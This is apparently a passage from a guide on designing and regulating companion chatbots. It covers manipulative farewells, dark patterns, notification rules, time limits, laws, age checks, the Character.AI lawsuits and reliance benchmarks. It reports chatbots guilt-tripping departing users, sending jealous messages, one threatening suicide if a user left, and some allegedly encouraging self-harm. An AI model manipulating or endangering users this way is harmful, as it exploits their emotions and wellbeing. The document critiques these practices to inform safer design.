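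The curiosity hook showed no such penalty. The difference of about 3 points in its favour could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 3 or 4. People were no more inclined to warn others about the app than after a neutral reply. An A/B test would therefore probably show more messages and no more cancellations, and the team would keep the hook. On a subscription, the extra messages cost the company about a third of a cent per goodbye, too little to change that decision.

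Participants rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't intend to leave because of it. Telling users about the tactic may therefore not be enough to make them punish companies for using it.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the hook works. Participants imagined using an app instead of deciding whether to cancel one they already used, and resentment might build up over months. The experiment's neutral reply was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", so the hook might have looked worse beside a friendly goodbye. Even so, a team cannot rely on its usual measures to reject the most effective tactic, so it has to rule that tactic out in advance.

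### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

The experiments cover a single goodbye to an unfamiliar chatbot. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes what can happen later, based on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen of them also kept a diary with excerpts from their chats. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to benefit the product.

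An ordinary dark pattern, such as a tiny "X" beside a large "subscribe" button, exploits inattention, and people can learn to look for the "X". A relationship-based pattern instead exploits habits that people need elsewhere in life, such as reassuring someone who seems hurt or making up after a quarrel, so users can't easily protect themselves from it without becoming less kind.

One woman decided to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a person, but the reply frightened her and left her wary of trying an AI relationship again. When another participant visited her human boyfriend's city, her companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. A third described an AI boyfriend who would angrily block her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages trying to win him back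 and then had to pay to continue.

The clearest case of exploitation is a quarrel in which the user runs out of free messages and has to pay to repair a relationship that the product itself has damaged. This combines two features that are fair separately. A daily limit on free messages is a fair way to sell a chatbot, and so is a character with a temper, if the user wants one. A team that reviewed each feature on its own would probably approve both.

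The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common any of this is. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to" hold on to their users, but interviews with users can't establish what designers intended.

### Who wrote the line

A manipulative goodbye can get into a product in at least four ways. A designer may write "be sad when the user leaves" into the persona instructions. Training may reward whatever keeps people writing. A user who creates a character may make it clingy. Or the model may imitate the many novels and films in which lovers beg each other to stay.

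De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains their results, and the differences between apps only hint at an answer. The Replika test used the company's own companion, so amateur writers can't explain its 31% rate. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, offer many different characters, and a line in which a character grabs someone's arm reads like role-play. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published a method for training chatbots to keep people talking. Its models may have changed since then, but training on engagement does not seem to lead inevitably to clingy goodbyes.

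A team can find the cause of manipulative replies to goodbyes by sending the same 200 farewells to four versions of its product: the model before engagement training, the model after it, the trained model with the company's persona instructions, and the full product with a creator's character added. If 4%, 5%, 6% and 40% of the replies are manipulative, the character descriptions are the main problem, and retraining the model would be expensive and wouldn't address it. If the rate instead jumps between the first two versions, the team should look at its reward signal.

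The reason a character resists goodbyes affects what the company should fix more than it affects who is responsible. A creator who writes a character that threatens suicide deserves some blame, but may be a teenager copying a favourite book, and cannot test what the character will say to thousands of strangers. The company chooses the training signal, decides which characters to promote, and can see how often each one resists a goodbye, so it is responsible for a pattern of such replies. It is not responsible in the same way for a single reply it could not have foreseen.

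Some adults want a possessive character, but the woman who received the suicide threat had not asked for one. Another user had based the character on a book the woman didn't know, and at first it seemed like a gentleman. A character can refuse to let the heroine leave the castle, as long as the app lets the user playing her leave the chat.

### Levels, currency and the way out

Features outside the conversation also make an app hard to leave. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted walk-throughs of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from installation to cancelling a paid subscription. They counted 87 dark patterns that hid or distorted information, 100 that skewed the user's choices, and 89 others.

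| App | Hidden or distorted information | Skewed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 |

These counts are a poor way to rank harm. An app with more screens has more places to find a dark pattern, and a small "X" button counts as much as a misleading claim about what a subscription includes. The researchers also disagreed about 12% of the "other" cases, such as advertisements that could be seen as manipulation or ordinary marketing. The features they describe are more useful to a designer than the totals.

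When the researchers told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Replika's and Linky's asked for a reason. HiWaifu's was slightly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of its own blank face. These were single replies, so they don't show what each app usually does. The instructions for cancelling were also unclear in every app except Nomi, so a user of Replika or Linky could be asked for a reason and then struggle to find out how to cancel. HiWaifu adds a smaller obstacle, a pop-up showing similar characters whenever someone closes a chat.

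All five apps sell in-app currency, which makes prices harder to follow. Suppose 500 coins cost $5 and a gift for the companion costs 150 coins. After three gifts, the user has 50 coins left, worth 50 cents but too few for another gift, and the obvious way to avoid wasting them is to buy more. Replika's companion also appears behind the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it, so declining can feel like disappointing someone.

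Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency for opening the app each day, and Linky puts this reward on the subscription page. The three apps also assign a level to the relationship. In Paradot, users earn "relationship points", and higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. A level in an ordinary game usually reflects skill or progress through a story. These apps present the level as a measure of how close the user is to the companion, but it reflects how much they have used the app.

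Games have used such rewards for decades, and many adults enjoy them. Levels could even do some good in a companion app by slowing the pace of intimacy, but only if they depend on how much time has passed. If a romantic storyline opens after a month whether the user has sent 50 messages or 5,000, users have no reason to keep chatting to reach it. A level that rises with messages or purchases slows intimacy only for people who use the app moderately.

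### Messages the user did not ask for

Proactive messages reach people after they have left the app. All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues gave users reasons to return at particular times, through daily rewards, notifications, or characters that expressed worry when users had been away. Linky was the most insistent, sending dozens of notifications a day. Most were sexually suggestive, and it was often unclear whether a person or an AI character had written them. To turn them off, users had to change at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users currency for switching notifications on.

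Meta took a more restrained approach, at least on paper. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes guidelines that Business Insider obtained from Alignerr, a company helping to train Meta's customisable chatbots. According to the guidelines, the project, called "Omni", will provide value to users and ultimately improve "re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder reports that a bot may write first only if the user has sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and that it may send only one follow-up. If the user doesn't answer, the bot must stop, as SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported.

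Stopping after one unanswered message is a good rule because it takes the lack of a reply as a sign that the person doesn't want more messages. The five-message threshold is a much weaker safeguard, since anyone who tries a character for ten minutes will pass it. The limit also seems to apply to each bot separately, so someone who has tried twelve characters could receive twelve messages. A person who replies every time presumably stays eligible for more. The rule therefore protects people who have lost interest better than people who find their companion's messages hard to ignore.

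Limiting the number of messages also doesn't control their content. The companion that asked why a user was with her boyfriend could have done so within a one-message limit. Even a friendly message can mislead. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants suspected that the platform sent her companion's messages partly to nudge her to chat. She still came to think that the companion might need company more than she did and could feel alive only by talking to her.

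A companion chatbot can have good reason to message first. Someone who lives alone may like a good-morning message, and a reminder to take medicine is useful only if it arrives unprompted. Users can ask for both in advance, so a company that believes people want such messages loses little by making them opt-in.

### The complaint about Replika

On 28 January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to investigate Luka, the developer of Replika. Encode, one of the groups, says the complaint alleges deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka's advertisements promised emotional and therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research, and used testimonials from people who did not exist.

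Some of the allegations against Replika concern the design of the product itself. Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, reports that Replika allegedly sent users a blurred "romantic" image that opened an offer for the premium version when tapped. This tactic uses curiosity to sell an upgrade. The complaint also alleges that companions suggested upgrading during especially emotional or sexual parts of a conversation. Replika did not respond to TIME's requests for comment.

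These are accusations by campaigners, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them. Investigators could check whether the testimonials came from real customers, and could use Luka's records to see whether offers appeared more often in emotional conversations than in ordinary ones. Proving that the design made people dependent would be much harder, for the same reasons that researchers have struggled to prove it.

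Chow also notes a political obstacle. Andrew Ferguson, then the FTC's new head, had written that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". That is a fair objection to a law against making customers feel guilty, but a weaker one to a rule about when a company may ask for money, because an inspector could check when an offer was made without judging what anyone should feel.

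As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced any action against Luka over the complaint. Nineteen months after the groups submitted it, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) still described it only as a 67-page filing. Separately, the FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into seven AI companies and their chatbots' effects on young people, which the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed. A year later, it was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). Any ruling on Replika may be a long way off, which gives other companies a reason to review their own upgrade prompts before then.

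### A good goodbye

Suppose a user of the invented app writes that they are going to bed because they have an early start. A good reply would be:

> "Sleep well, and good luck in the morning."

The first reply to a goodbye should be short and warm, and it should need no answer. It shouldn't ask a question, raise a new topic, make an offer or claim that the chatbot will suffer. Warmth matters because some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt worse after saying goodbye to a cold chatbot. "Tell me all about it tomorrow" is a borderline case. A friend might say it, but it also creates an appointment, so the team should leave it out by default.

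The rule should apply to every character, including those users create, and to people who say they are cancelling or deleting the app. The one exception should be when someone has just mentioned wanting to die. The chatbot should then respond to that and offer a way to reach help, even if the message ends with "goodbye".

Before release, the team can send 200 farewells to the default companion and to each of the most popular characters, and have people read the replies. After release, it should track how many users have to say goodbye twice. A rise in that number suggests that the chatbot has started to delay people who are trying to leave, even if the cancellation rate hasn't changed.

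### A fair notification

The user should choose whether the companion may write first, what about, and at what time. The default should be off, and a single switch should silence everything. For someone who has asked for help keeping in touch with family, a fair notification might be:

> "You asked for a reminder to ring your sister at six."

This message encourages the user to contact another person, and the user can read all of it without opening the app. "I've been thinking about you all day" is false and gives the user no information. The team should ban messages that mention the user's absence, express jealousy or hint at a secret. It should also keep anything the user has confided out of notifications, since anyone nearby can read a lock screen.

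Meta's rule of stopping after one unanswered message is worth copying, with a single limit shared across all of a user's characters. To check whether people value the messages, the team can tell everyone who opts in that the messages may be switched off at some point, then switch them off for a random group of those users. If hardly anyone turns them back on, the messages probably benefited the company more than the users.

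### A paid feature that does not trade on distress

A company should show prices in real money and explain what a feature includes before the user starts using it. Offers should appear on a fixed screen, worded as coming from the app. The companion should not make offers, react to a purchase, or send anything that the user must pay to see. The app should not show an offer in reply to a goodbye, a quarrel or a painful disclosure. Cancelling should take no more steps than subscribing, and the companion should not be involved.

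Message limits need more care, because a free user can reach one in the middle of a bad evening. The invented app could try to detect distress and lift the limit, but mood detection is unreliable, and the exception would give people a reason to sound upset. It would be simpler to give everyone a chance to finish. When users reach 50 messages in a day, the app could tell them they have 20 more before the chat pauses until the next day, and show the subscription offer only the next time they open the app.

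If the 10,000 free users who reach the limit in a month each reach it once, the extra messages would cost at most $200. The later offer would also win fewer subscribers than one that interrupts a conversation. If half as many people subscribed, the app would gain $500 a month in new subscriptions instead of $1,000. Some of the lost $500 would have come from people who just wanted more messages, and some from people who couldn't bear to stop mid-conversation. The company can't tell the two groups apart from its sales figures, so it should accept the loss.

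## Adding breaks, time limits and age restrictions

The invented app's 50-message limit slows free users, but anyone can pay $10 a month to remove it. A limit meant to protect people has to apply to subscribers too, because many of the heaviest users probably subscribe. The team then has to decide how forceful the limit should be, how the app should count time, and whether children should be allowed to use it at all.

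### From a usage display to excluding minors

The options below are ordered roughly from gentlest to strictest. A daily cap blocks further use once someone reaches that day's limit. A lockout closes the app for a fixed period, such as midnight to 6 a.m., regardless of how much the person has used it.

| Option | What triggers it | Whom it interrupts | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage display | Opening the app or a settings page | Nobody | They don't look |
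| Break reminder | A set time in use, such as an hour | Anyone who chats that long | They dismiss it with a tap |
| "Not human" reminder | The start of a chat, then a set interval | Everyone at first, then people in long chats | They dismiss it or stop noticing it |
| Slower replies | A set number of messages or minutes | Heavy users, for as long as they continue | They do something else while waiting, or open another chatbot |
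| Daily cap | The day's total | Heavy users, once a day | They use a second account or another app |
| Lockout | A time of day, or repeated use beyond the cap | Anyone who meets the condition, for hours or days | As with a cap |
| Exclusion of minors | The result of an age check | Minors, and adults the check misjudges | They give a false birthday or borrow an adult's account |

If a company slows a chatbot's replies to protect users, a typing indicator during the pause may make the chatbot seem to be thinking, and so more human. A plain countdown avoids this. The delay also loses its protective purpose if the company sells a way around it, as Character.AI allegedly did with its "slow mode".

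A message cap can save the company money whether or not it helps users. On the invented app, a subscriber who sends more than 10,000 messages a month costs more than the subscription brings in, so a cap at that level would cut losses. A company that presents such a cap as a wellbeing measure should be able to explain why it chose that number. On an advertising-funded app, the same cap would lose the company money, so it would be better evidence that the company intended to help users.

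A lockout carries the most risk for an individual, because someone who is desperate at 1 a.m. may lose access to the one thing they talk to. Any cap or lockout therefore needs an exception for crisis help, and it should let the user finish the exchange they are in.

### How the clock is set

The effect of a time limit depends as much on how the app counts time as on the length of the limit. Suppose a reminder appears after three hours of continuous use, and the app starts a new session whenever someone has been away for 15 minutes. A person who has ten 25-minute sessions, half an hour apart, uses the chatbot for four hours and ten minutes but never sees the reminder, because the count restarts after each break.

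A daily total would catch this person but could miss somebody else, as the table shows. Each rule in it works alone.

| Pattern of use | Total | Three-hour reminder, per session | One-hour limit, per session | Two-hour limit, per calendar day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sessions of 25 minutes in one day | 4 h 10 min | Never | Never | 20 minutes into the fifth session |
| One session from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 4 h | At 1 a.m. | At 11 p.m. | Never, because the count resets at midnight |
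| One session of 70 minutes | 1 h 10 min | Never | After an hour | Never |

Counting use over the previous 24 hours instead of a calendar day prevents users from getting a new allowance at midnight. The team must also decide what counts as use. If the clock runs until someone has been idle for 15 minutes, a person who sends one message every ten minutes while working will reach three hours after about 18 messages. Counting only the minutes in which someone reads or writes is fairer, though harder to measure. The total should cover all the characters in an app, or a user could get a new allowance by switching characters.

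Three hours is a high threshold. Character.AI's users reportedly averaged 75 minutes a day, so a typical user would not have seen a three-hour reminder even if they spent all that time in one sitting.

### Whether interruptions work

No company or university appears to have published a trial of break reminders or time limits in a companion chatbot. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, but does not seem to have released data on how people responded. The closest evidence comes from phones, social media and games. Those results may not apply to companion chatbots, which can act hurt when someone stops using them.

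Limits that people choose for themselves reduce phone use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a trial with about 2,000 US adults and let a random group set daily limits on social media, web browsers and YouTube. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so a person tempted to scroll could not raise it immediately. Over twelve weeks, access to these limits cut use of the apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

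Short pauses also show promise on phones. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of an app called one sec, which makes people wait a few seconds before a chosen app opens and then asks whether they still want to open it. Users backed out of 36% of attempts, and by the sixth week they tried to open the chosen apps 37% less often than in the first. In a separate experiment, the option to back out mattered most, while a message inviting people to reflect had no clear effect. People who use such an app presumably want to cut down already, so the results probably overstate how well it would work for others.

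Reminders that a company sets and a user can dismiss look much weaker. TikTok gave teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of daily use. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day before the prompt to 107 minutes with it, according to internal TikTok documents quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky and reported by NPR in 2024. After a change like that, a team could truthfully announce a one-hour limit for teenagers even though their use had barely changed.

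Even compulsory limits can fail to reduce heavy use. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of play and found that the share of accounts with heavy play rose slightly afterwards. Their data did not separate children from adults, so heavy play could have fallen among children without showing up in the total.

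Using a product less does not always make people feel better, and using a companion chatbot less could make some feel worse. Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018) asked students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day for three weeks, and those students became less lonely than others who carried on as usual. But students have other people nearby, while a housebound user who loses an hour of conversation with a companion chatbot may have only television to replace it.

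This evidence favours limits that adults choose in advance and cannot loosen on impulse. It gives little reason to expect a pop-up with an "OK" button to reduce use much. A team can test its own reminders by withholding them from a random group of users and comparing the two groups' total time over a month. If reminders shorten sessions but the number of sessions rises by as much, people are coming back to make up the time.

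### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Several laws require a chatbot to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argued that people can know something is an AI and still start treating it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process", according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025).

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminders that a chatbot isn't human may harm the people they are supposed to protect. Most companion users already know they are talking to software. For someone with nobody else to talk to, the notice may mainly remind them that they are alone. It could also arrive straight after a painful disclosure and feel like a rejection. Some users confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't a person and won't judge them or gossip, and the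 notice might even encourage them to confide in it.

There are two good replies. First, the notice also serves people who don't already know they are talking to an AI. Children, people with dementia and people who are losing touch with reality may need to see it more than once, and a company often can't tell which users they are. Second, most of the possible harm comes from the notice's timing and wording, which the company controls. A small banner reading "You are talking to an AI" is less hurtful than a character stopping mid-conversation to announce that it is not real.

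Neither side can cite a trial of these reminders with isolated users. The closest evidence is that some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt worse after a cold goodbye, which supports the concern about tone but is little evidence of how users react to being told the companion is artificial. Given this uncertainty, a permanent label is the better default, with spoken or pop-up reminders only where the law requires them. A rule that requires a reminder "at least every three hours" allows one after two and a half, so the app can use a natural pause before the deadline. The app should deliver the notice in its own voice, not the companion's, because a companion that sounds sad about being artificial would defeat the purpose.

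### What the law already fixes

New York, California, Connecticut, the European Union and China have legislated on this, but they regulate different things. The table gives the legal position on 5 December 2026.

| Law | What triggers a duty | Interval | Ages | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | Any companion conversation | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | All | Up to $15,000 a day; attorney general | In force since 5 November 2025 |
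| California, SB 243 | A continuing conversation with a known minor | Every three hours: take a break, and not human | Known minors | Private suits for $1,000 a violation, or actual damages if greater | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 | A child's use of a companion | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | Under 18 | Suits by public prosecutors, and by children who suffer actual harm | Signed; time limits start 1 July 2027 |
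| Connecticut, SB 5 | A companion that a reasonable person would take for a human | A constant notice, or one at the start and then hourly (minors) or every three hours (adults) | All | Unfair trade practice; attorney general only | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Direct interaction with an AI, unless that is obvious | Once, by the first interaction | All | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a missing notice; €35 million or 7% for banned manipulation | Manipulation ban since February 2025; notice since August 2026 |
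| China, interim measures | Human-like interaction services | A break prompt after two hours of continuous use, in the 2025 draft | All in the draft, with extra rules for minors | Warnings, correction orders and suspension, in the draft | Final measures in force since 15 July 2026 |

New York's rule is the simplest. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York Legislature, 2025) requires the notice to say that the user "is not communicating with a human", but doesn't require it to suggest a break. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day and notes that individuals can't sue. If the invented app went without the notice for 30 days, its operator could owe $450,000, equal to nine months of the app's revenue.

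An early version of California's SB 243 would have covered users of all ages. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), dropped both rules. Its reminders apply only to someone the company "knows is a minor", which gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages. The law also doesn't define "continuing" interactions, so a company could count each session separately, and a user with ten short sessions would see no reminder.

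SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, fixes much of this. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits a child to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day across all the companions an operator controls. A child having those ten short sessions would therefore be cut off during the fifth, even after changing characters, but could still move to another company's app. Memory between conversations and push notifications must also be off by default, and only a parent can change any of these settings.

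The same law covers several behaviors that engagement training might encourage. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking breaks. Connecticut's similar list for minors includes feigned loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. For adults, these tactics are still left largely to the company's ethical judgment and general consumer law.

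California may have accidentally created a six-month gap in which it doesn't require break reminders for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new act repeals SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties don't begin until 1 July. A company that already shows the reminders would save almost nothing by switching them off.

The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed a draft of the bill unless legislators amended it, though it called the bill a step in the right direction. But OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law requires risk assessments and independent audits, which a large company can afford more easily than the invented app could on $50,000 a month.

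The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is easier to comply with than its hourly interval suggests. A written notice that stays on screen throughout satisfies the rule without interrupting anyone, and a companion that no reasonable person would mistake for a human needs no notice. Washington and Georgia use the same intervals of one hour for minors and three for adults, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, which suggests that companies may apply the shorter interval to everyone for simplicity.

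The EU's AI Act requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, at the latest at the first interaction (Article 50), but it doesn't require them to repeat the notice or remind users to take breaks. Article 5, which matters more for companion chatbots, prohibits manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where these materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Loneliness is not on that list. A regulator might argue that severe isolation is a social situation, but would also have to prove that significant harm had occurred or was likely.

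China has gone furthest in regulating dependence itself. Its 2025 draft required a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and systems to assess users' emotions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant move beyond content control, but noted that its effect would depend on whether "emotional interaction" covered only companions or nearly every chatbot. The government published the final measures on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Companies should take the break interval from the final text, which may differ from the draft. The requirement to assess emotions also creates a risk, because companies could use the same systems to identify dependent users and sell to them.

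### Checking ages

Limits for minors only work if a company knows who the minors are. From 2027, California will make companies either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The second option would limit adults to two hours a day until the company knew they were adults. It would also rule out romance, so a romantic companion app has little choice but to check users' ages.

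For apps, the phone's operating system will do most of the age checking. It will collect the user's age when someone sets up an account and pass the developer an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The companion company then doesn't have to collect birthdays, but the bracket will be wrong if a child uses a parent's phone. Websites need another method. Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed regulations would accept facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not a box where users enter their own age.

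Suppose 5,000 of the invented app's 100,000 weekly users are under 18. A face check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults would stop 4,500 minors and 4,750 adults, and miss 500 minors. Just over half of the people it stopped would be adults, who would then have to show a document or lose their companion. A more lenient check would stop fewer adults but miss more minors.

Asking users for a passport to prove their age creates a privacy risk, because the company could then connect a name and face to intimate conversations. An outside checker that returns only "adult" or "not adult" and deletes the document is much safer. If many long-standing adult users leave at the age check, that is a sign the team has set it up badly.

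Whether to exclude minors altogether is a harder decision. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature bill analysis, he objected to "such broad restrictions" on the use of conversational AI. Some teenagers find it easier to rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot than to begin it with a parent, and a ban may push them to an app with no safeguards. But adults have a stronger claim than teenagers to decide for themselves, and nobody has shown that companions give teenagers a lasting benefit. Products built around romance or heavy emotional dependence should exclude minors. A general assistant can reasonably admit teenagers with tight limits on companionship.

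### A set of limits for the invented app

The invented app sells romance, so it would exclude minors. For adults, it could count active use across all characters over the previous 24 hours. It would show a reminder at the first pause after one hour of use, and again after every further two hours. Someone who had ten 25-minute sessions in that period would see the reminder early in the third session and again in the eighth. It would say how long the user had chatted that day, that the companion is an AI, and that now might be a good time for a break. The app would also permanently label the companion as an AI.

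Adults could also set a daily cap. A lower cap would take effect immediately, but a higher one would start the next day. The app would ask each new user to choose or decline a cap on a settings screen, without involving the companion. A compulsory cap for adults would be hard to justify on present evidence, because nobody knows what level would help and the people it would affect most may have the least other company.

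### Character.AI and its younger users

Under pressure from lawsuits, Character.AI adopted most of these options, from weakest to strongest. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida. She alleged that one of the company's chatbots had urged him to end his life. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the suit also alleged an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with the chatbot and prompted several states to investigate.

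In December 2024 Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers, parental controls, and a notice after an hour on the platform. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they had a daily chat limit that began at two hours and shrank. Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's suit in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

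Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed a heavily redacted complaint against the company in the same month. He filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, five days before Character.AI entered bankruptcy. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports the state's allegations that in 2025 one chatbot insulted a user's appearance and told them to starve, and that another encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 a user allegedly told the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive and urged them to kill themselves.

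These are allegations, and the circumstances of the chats are unclear. At least some of the users were children, according to the filing, which does not give everyone's age. The examples also date from a year when the company changed its product. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, though one journalist's test can't rule it out. The email to the help centre may matter most in court, because it would show that the company had been warned.

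A time notice could not have prevented any of this, because a chatbot can encourage self-harm in the first five minutes, long before an hourly reminder or a two-hour cap applies. Time limits address dependence, not dangerous replies. Ending open-ended chat addressed both, but the company took 13 months after Garcia sued to do so. The states investigating the company also regard its restrictions on minors as incomplete.

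### Engagement as a product defect

Kentucky calls Character.AI's products defective. In US law, the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes, often without proof of carelessness. Many states treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. Some instead treat a product as defective if it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it should have known about.

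Applied to a companion, the theory is that features the company chose caused the injury. A plaintiff might point to a character that insists it is real, a reward for constant use or the lack of an age check, and then to a safer version the company could have built. The audit of goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues is useful to such a plaintiff because one of the six apps never used a manipulative farewell. The theory also avoids the difficulty of blaming the company for particular sentences that nobody there wrote or approved.

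A company's simplest defence is that a chatbot is a service or a set of ideas, whereas product law was made for physical things. Companies can also dispute the cause. A teenager who dies by suicide may have had an illness, trouble at school or access to a weapon, so it is hard to show that a design feature made the difference. A company may add that a user wrote the character or broke the company's rules. Google's defence, according to its spokesman, is that it played no part in developing Character.AI's products.

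Free speech is the most far-reaching defence. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict or punish speech, and in 2011 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, and she treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The settlement ended the case before a higher court could review that reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree.

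The defence is stronger against a ban on romantic talk than against a two-hour limit. The limit applies whatever the conversation is about, but the ban depends on content, and courts examine content-based rules much more strictly. Compulsory notices can also be challenged because they make a company say something. Courts usually allow governments to require plain facts in commercial settings, such as "this is not a human". "Take a break" is advice, so a rule requiring it may be easier to challenge.

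A team that tests a safer design and shelves it because it reduces use creates the evidence a plaintiff would need. A company that never looks for a safer design may be no better protected, though some company lawyers might conclude that it is better not to test. In its complaint, Kentucky also treats the absence of safeguards as a fault, calling the product an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment".

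## Testing for emotional reliance before and after launch

Releasing a companion chatbot and waiting for complaints is effectively an uncontrolled experiment. Someone who has to approve such a product, or audit it later, can do better in five steps: write down what the chatbot must not do, test for it with scripted messages, test again in long simulated conversations, release the product to a small group, and then follow its heaviest users for months. The follow-up is necessary even if the test scores are good, because scripts and simulations test only the chatbot, and whether people come to rely on it becomes clear only after release.

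### What the chatbot must not do

A usable rule describes something a reader could find in a transcript. "Don't foster dependence" is too vague to test. For the invented app, the rules might forbid telling users it needs them, comparing itself favourably with their friends, delaying a goodbye, or making an offer straight after a painful disclosure. Each rule needs an example of a reply that breaks it and a similar one that doesn't. For example, the app could say "I'm glad you told me" but not "I'm glad you told me and not your sister".

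Even experts disagree about borderline replies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two verdicts would agree half the time. Before testing, a team should have two people label the same 100 replies separately, then rewrite the labeling rules wherever they disagree.

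### Scripted messages

Two public benchmarks, each a fixed set of test messages with a scoring method, cover companion behaviour. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) based the first, *INTIMA*, on 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI. They identified 31 things users do, such as naming the chatbot, grieving or preferring it to people, and had language models write 368 messages reflecting these behaviours. Another model rates the chatbot's reply to each message on eight traits. Four encourage companionship: agreeing too readily, seeming human, prolonging the conversation and presenting itself as better than people. The other four set boundaries: suggesting human contact, admitting it can't replace a professional, explaining that it is a program and declining a human role.

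Kaffee and colleagues tested four models in 2025. All four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to decline a human role when users professed love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they disclosed loneliness or grief. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just as users become more vulnerable. Their results support this better for Claude than for o3-mini, which set more boundaries with vulnerable users than Claude did.

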